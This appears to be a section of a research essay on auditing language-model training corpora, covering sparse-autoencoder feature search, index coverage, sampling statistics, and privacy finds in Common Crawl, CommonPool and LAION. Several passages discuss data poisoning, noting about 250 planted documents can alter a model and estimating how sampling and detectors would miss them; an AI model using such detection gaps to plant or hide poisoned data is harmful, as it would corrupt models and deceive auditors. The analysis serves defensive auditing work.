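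Some of these properties are hard to find by other means. When the group searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop," an embedding search returned a text about repetitive loops, while a search using the features found one that repeated the same French words over and over. The group also clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by content, such as money or travel times. Using only the features related to step-by-step reasoning grouped them by how people had written them, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since." These clusters were generally less clear-cut, and the researchers had to decide beforehand to look for reasoning style.

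### Comparing datasets

To compare two datasets, the program calculates the share of documents with each feature in both and lists the features with the largest differences. Jiang and colleagues first tested this on known differences between film genres and between answers rewritten in different tones. They scored each result from 0 to 1 on how well it matched the known difference. The features scored 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones, while GPT-5, given the same texts, scored 0.90 and 0.78. For simple comparisons, asking a language model worked about as well or better.

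The features did better at comparing one model's answers with those of nine others. The group found, for instance, that Grok-4 asks users to clarify their requests unusually often. The paper reports that the method used one half to one eighth as many tokens as having a language model annotate the differences. The saving was largest in these comparisons of many models, which used 3.5 million tokens instead of 25 to 28 million, because the program can reuse each text's features while the language model has to read the texts again for every comparison. For two datasets, the saving was only about a factor of two. The saving in money may be smaller, because more than two thirds of the 3.5 million tokens went through the 70-billion-parameter reader, which may cost more per token than the small commercial model that did the annotation.

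### Finding unexpected combinations

The same features can show which properties tend to occur together. For two features *i* and *j*, Jiang and colleagues calculate

log[*p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*)*p*(*j*))] / log[1 / *p*(*i*, *j*)],

where *p*(*i*) is the share of texts with feature *i* and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share with both. If two features occur in the same ten texts out of 1,000 and nowhere else, the score is 1. If each occurs in 100 texts and they overlap in ten, the score is 0, because chance alone would produce that overlap. The program then discards pairs with similar names, such as "dog" and "pet," since nobody would be surprised to see those together.

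Researchers tested the method by planting ten generated texts among 990 from The Pile. The planted texts had odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, the rules of baseball in slang, or conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The method recovered the combinations. A language model given all 1,000 texts at once found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

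In a larger test, the language model read 10,000 texts in ten batches of 1,000 and looked for four combinations. It succeeded in one of 40 attempts when each kind of planted text made up 0.2 percent of the corpus, and in 19 of 40 at 1 percent. The features still pointed to the planted texts, but the group identified the relevant pairs with lists of keywords, which someone who didn't know what to search for wouldn't have. The autoencoder's 61,521 named features form almost 1.9 billion pairs, so even a strict cutoff can leave a long list to read.

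In a sample of 5,000 ordinary texts from The Pile, the method linked the question-and-answer format with software, and biographies with lists of categories. The first pair comes from Stack Exchange and the second from Wikipedia, both well-known sources of the corpus. According to the paper, a language model failed to find similar pairs, but the first of that model's suggestions listed in the paper is programming topics in a question-and-answer format.

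The most useful discovery came from 10,000 examples of post-training data for Tulu-3, an open model from Ai2. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in prompts often occurred with a feature for "hope" in the answers. The researchers read the examples and found answers to mathematics problems that contained the phrase "I hope it is correct." They then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts they had written and found that it had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems that had several parts and mentioned a character. It sometimes used the phrase for programming problems too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model, never used it.

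The Tulu-3 paper includes the instruction used to make another model write the phrase, but hardly anyone would have thought to search for it, and the language model given the same data did not find the connection. Now that the phrase is known, infini-gram or any other exact search could count it in a fraction of a second. The tests with new prompts are stronger evidence about the model than a match in the data would be, although the group did not retrain Tulu-3 without the phrase.

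### What the reader misses

None of these experiments used more than 10,000 texts at a time. Running a 70-billion-parameter reader over all of Essential-Web would take far more than the 90,000 GPU-hours that a 0.5-billion-parameter model needed, so researchers have to work with samples. Goodfire's service also accepts at most 2,048 tokens, and the group chose only texts shorter than that. Most web pages fit within this limit, but a typical academic paper is more than twice as long.

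A feature name based on ten phrases can be too broad or wrong, and the group had to rename many features before using them. A general feature can also fail to activate on a text because a more specific one activates instead, a problem called feature absorption. For example, a feature for boats might not activate on a document about ferries, so its absence is weak evidence that a document doesn't mention boats.

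About 4,000 of the autoencoder's 65,536 features have no description. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire removed many features related to harmful content. Removing them could make sense for a public service, but it is a serious drawback for anyone checking a corpus for abuse or dangerous instructions.

The features that remain reflect one reader model and the million chatbot conversations used to train its autoencoder. In searches for properties of texts, the method worked better on chat and similar data than on other text. A different reader model would have different features, and a model trained from scratch on the corpus might not develop either set, so the features don't show how models in general represent the data. But they lead to claims that anyone can check against the text, such as that certain answers contain "I hope it is correct."

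### Known and unknown concepts

Many researchers have become skeptical of sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues summarize two large evaluations from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, and found that those using an autoencoder's features did no better than those using the model's own activations. Wu and colleagues found that four simpler methods were better than autoencoders at detecting 500 concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to such results by giving autoencoders a lower priority.

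Peng and colleagues argue that these results concern concepts the researcher already knows. An autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activation, so it should be worse at detecting a given concept. But an autoencoder supplies a list of concepts from which a program can pick out the relevant ones, while the other methods need someone to name the concept first. For example, researchers have used an autoencoder to find which properties of a news headline predict how many people click on it.

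The distinction is useful but less clean than the argument suggests. Searching for texts with a given property also starts from a known concept, yet the autoencoder's features matched or beat the other methods Jiang and colleagues tried at that task. An autoencoder's list of features, like WebOrganizer's list of categories, is fixed once training ends. It is far longer and nobody had to write it, but the autoencoder can reveal only concepts for which it has a feature.

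Peng and colleagues also point out that errors matter less in discovery, because researchers can check a suggested concept directly in the texts and then ignore the activations. This check catches false suggestions but not concepts the autoencoder misses. Jiang and colleagues planted harmless texts in their experiment. Repeating it with harmful ones would help show how much an auditor loses when those features are gone.

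## How much of a corpus remains unexamined?

How much of a corpus remains unexamined depends on what counts as examination. A program has labeled all 23.6 billion documents in Essential-Web, but people can have read only a tiny fraction of them.

A corpus might contain a web page that says "The ferry leaves at nine." Outsiders can obtain the page if the developer has released the corpus, and they can search for it if someone has built an index. A program may have counted its words or labeled it Transportation. Someone may have seen it in search results or read it in full. The table gives examples of these degrees of examination.

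| Degree of examination | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Obtainable | Training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct | All |
| Indexed | Training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct | All or nearly all |
| Indexed | Training data of Apertus | A third to 57% (estimate) |
| Indexed | Common Crawl | 6.5% (estimate) |
| Counted or labeled by a program | Essential-Web | All |
| Returned by someone's query | OLMo 2's pretraining corpus | 2% or less (a guess) |
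| Read by a person | Any corpus of 5 trillion tokens | Well under 1% (estimate) |

For a closed model, outsiders can't obtain the text at all, so for them every share is zero.

### How far the indexes reach

OLMo 2's training data has the best coverage. OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents, and Liu and colleagues left out only those sources from a later training stage that were already in the pretraining data.

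The Apertus index holds 8.6 trillion tokens, equal to 57 percent of the 15.2 trillion used in training. The share of training data it covers may be lower, because Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed supersets of the data for the first training phase, which used only about 5 trillion tokens. Some of the extra text went into later phases, and some may not have been used. If none of the extra text had been used, the index would cover about a third of the training data.

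Xu and colleagues first indexed three Common Crawl snapshots containing 28 TB of text, about 3 percent of the estimated 1,000 TB in the whole archive. They later added four more, bringing the total to 65 TB, or 6.5 percent.

Text outside an index can change a study's results. Xu and colleagues found at most 5.5 percent of GSM8K's questions in the corpora they first checked. In the published version of their paper, which covers more crawls, they report 74.2 percent. Unless they changed their method, one of the added crawls must contain most of the questions.

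### What people look up

The infini-gram API had answered 700 million queries by July 2025, but there doesn't seem to be a public record of what people asked. In published studies, researchers have searched for test questions, well-known facts, common sayings and sentences from models' answers. According to Ai2's August newsletter (Ai2, 2026), Tuhin Chakrabarty's group at Stony Brook University is using infini-gram to trace where the language in books flagged as AI-written comes from. Searches like these probably keep returning to the same well-known parts of the corpus.

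If one query in ten brought up a document that no earlier query had found, the queries would have reached 70 million documents, or about 2 percent of the 3.08 billion in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. This estimate is probably too high. The queries went to many indexes, and many were probably for counts alone, since *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* describes the API as a service for batch processing.

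A user who opens a document may read only part of it. OLMoTrace first displays 80 tokens around a match and expands this to 500 on request, but the average document in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus has almost 1,500 tokens.

### How long reading would take

At three quarters of a word per token, 5 trillion tokens come to 3.75 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 250 million hours to read them, or 125,000 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

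This also gives an upper limit on how much people have read. If 1,000 people had each spent a full working year reading such a corpus, with no two reading the same page, they would have covered 0.8 percent of it. The actual share is almost certainly far smaller, since most studies in this field report checking between a few dozen and a few thousand items by hand.

### What a sample can find

Researchers can read a random sample instead. Suppose a certain kind of document makes up a share *p* of the corpus. Each draw misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one such document is therefore

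1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a kind of document makes up a share *p* of the corpus, a random sample of *n* documents has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of missing it. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one, (1 − *p*)ⁿ has to be 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is almost exactly −*p*, so the sample needs about 3/*p* documents.

The reading times in this table are estimates for Essential-Web, whose documents average about 1,000 tokens, or three minutes of reading.

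| Share of the corpus | Documents needed for a 95% chance | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 9 months of work |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 76 working years |
| 250 in 23.6 billion | 280 million | 7,200 working years |

The last row matters because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 planted documents can alter a model's behavior.

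By the same rule, someone who reads 3,000 random documents without seeing a medical record can be 95 percent confident that such records make up less than 1 in 1,000 documents. Under that limit, Essential-Web could still contain more than 23 million of them.

A program can examine a much larger sample than a person can, but even 280 million documents are only 1.2 percent of Essential-Web. Spiesberger and colleagues computed embeddings for 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data. If 250 documents had been planted in that data, a random sample of the same size would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them.

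A sample of 280 million documents would include only two or three of the 250 planted documents on average, and the detector would have to recognize them. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary document in 10,000, it would produce about 28,000 false alarms in that sample. Scanning all of Essential-Web would find more of the planted documents but would also produce 2.4 million false alarms, which people would have to sort through to find at most 250 real cases.

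Labels help a reader who knows which ones to check. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports 14.1 million different combinations of primary labels among its documents, so the average combination covers about 1,700 documents. If all 250 planted documents were in one combination of that size, reading 20 documents from it would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But a reader who didn't know which combination to check would have to read 20 from each, or about 280 million documents in total, which is the same number as without labels.

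### Passwords and passports

Some searches have found sensitive material in data that was already public. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how the company Truffle Security scanned Common Crawl's December 2024 crawl, which has 2.67 billion pages. Using 20 servers, the company searched the crawl's 90,000 files with a program that recognizes many kinds of passwords and access keys and tests whether they still work. It found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages. The company published the result in February 2025, about two months after the crawl. Common Crawl had been releasing data for many years, so anyone could have run a similar scan on an older crawl.

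About one page in 1,000 contained a working credential, which is common enough for a sample of 3,000 raw pages to include one. One key for the service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times. But 37 percent of the credentials, or about 4,400, were on only one page each, so finding them all required a full scan. A person reading a sample might also have mistaken a working key for a meaningless string or an example.

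The title of Leon's article overstates what the scan established. DeepSeek hasn't released its training data, and the scan covered raw web files, not a finished training corpus. Many of the keys were in HTML and JavaScript code, much of which developers discard when they extract the text. The scan was still useful, because Leon's company helped the affected services revoke or replace several thousand keys.

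The discoveries in CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions, took longer. Its makers released it in April 2023, and according to the datasheet in *DataComp* (2023), it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. Two years later, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* searched a random 0.1 percent of it. The researchers used software to extract text from the images, then searched that text and the captions for keywords and personal information. They inspected many of the matches themselves and found credit cards, driver's licenses, passports and birth certificates. By then, people had downloaded DataComp's datasets, including CommonPool and smaller subsets, 2.2 million times.

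The search for résumés shows how much manual work this takes. Keywords matched 3,770 images, of which 3,634 were still online. The researchers removed illegible, irrelevant and obviously fake ones, which left 805. They linked 168 of these to real people by finding an online profile or news article with at least three matching details. From this they estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. They consider this a minimum because their keywords would have missed some. Searching the captions produced about 14,000 more possible matches, too many to check by hand, even though the sample was only a thousandth of the dataset.

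An audit after two years can also miss images that are no longer available. CommonPool consists of links to images, and 21.4 percent of the links in the sample no longer worked. People who downloaded the dataset earlier may have images that the auditors never saw.

LAION-5B, an older image dataset that overlaps with CommonPool, was public for more than a year before the researcher David Thiel found child sexual abuse material in it. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version the following August. It had offered a search tool to let people look for images of themselves, and one person found their own medical records in the dataset. A LAION developer replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

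### Is most of the text too repetitive to need reading?

Arguably, nobody needs to read a whole corpus, because much of it is repetitive and a sample describes the common content well. For example, deduplication removed about three quarters of the documents in Dolma 3.

Sampling also works very well for common content. The 95 percent margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* documents is about

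1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a topic makes up 8 percent of a corpus, a sample of 10,000 documents is enough to estimate its share to within about half a percentage point. The precision doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so the same sample would do for 100 trillion tokens. Reading the sample would take one person about three months. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) checked NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC by sampling 10,000 documents from each of its five quality tiers. They found that even the "high" tier contained pages of pure marketing.

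The objection is right about describing a corpus's typical contents, but not about finding rare content. Essential AI had already removed duplicates from Essential-Web, so the estimate of 280 million documents is for a corpus with much of the repetition gone. Boilerplate and popular articles are repeated most, and reading them once instead of many times does little to help find a document that occurs only once.

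Sampling can miss rare documents that matter. Most individual pages among billions probably have little effect on a model, but the planted documents are an exception, and some documents matter for reasons other than their effect on the model. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* notes that the mere presence of sensitive content can be enough to make privacy law relevant. Similarly, an accurate estimate of the share of fiction in a corpus doesn't tell a novelist whether it contains her book.

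Altemir Mariñas and colleagues argue that guaranteeing a model's safety requires coverage of its full training data, and they consider samples suitable only for exploration. Even a full index would not be enough to guarantee safety, though, because it returns only what people search for.

### Can a language model do the reading?

A language model can process every document in a corpus, and doing so no longer takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Idahl and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to annotate documents of up to 64,000 tokens with 18 properties, including writing quality, commercial bias and the presence of personal information. One property is a one-sentence description in free text rather than a label from a fixed list. The researchers released annotations for just over 3 billion documents from seven collections, mostly in European languages. Annotating about 500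 million of these took three and a half hours on 3,936 A100 GPUs.

On the newer H100 processor, the model takes 10.3 hours per million documents. At that rate, reading all of Essential-Web would take about 243,000 processor-hours. The documents in the speed test averaged about 1,050 tokens, much like those in Essential-Web, so the estimate should be reasonable. At an assumed $2 an hour, the run would cost about $490,000. A more capable commercial model, at an assumed $1 per million tokens read, would cost $24 million for the 24 trillion tokens, plus the cost of the model's answers.

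People would then have to read the descriptions, which would take 2,000 working years for all 3 billion if each has about 20 words. The descriptions are more useful for searching. A search for "medical history" might find a page that never uses those words, as long as the page's description includes the subject. But a one-sentence description can't include everything in a long document, so it could easily omit a patient's name in the middle of a forum discussion.

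It is also unclear how reliable the forms are. On 3,000 test documents, the model's overall agreement with Gemini 3 Pro was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. The test left out the descriptions. Idahl and colleagues did not compare the model's answers with human judgments, and they acknowledge that the two models may make the same mistakes.

The model's training data also had a gap. Commercial models supplied most of the example answers, but their providers' content filters sometimes blocked problematic documents. The researchers labeled a small number of documents by hand to compensate. The paper doesn't report a separate test of how well the model handles problematic documents, which an auditor looking for abuse or dangerous instructions would need to know.
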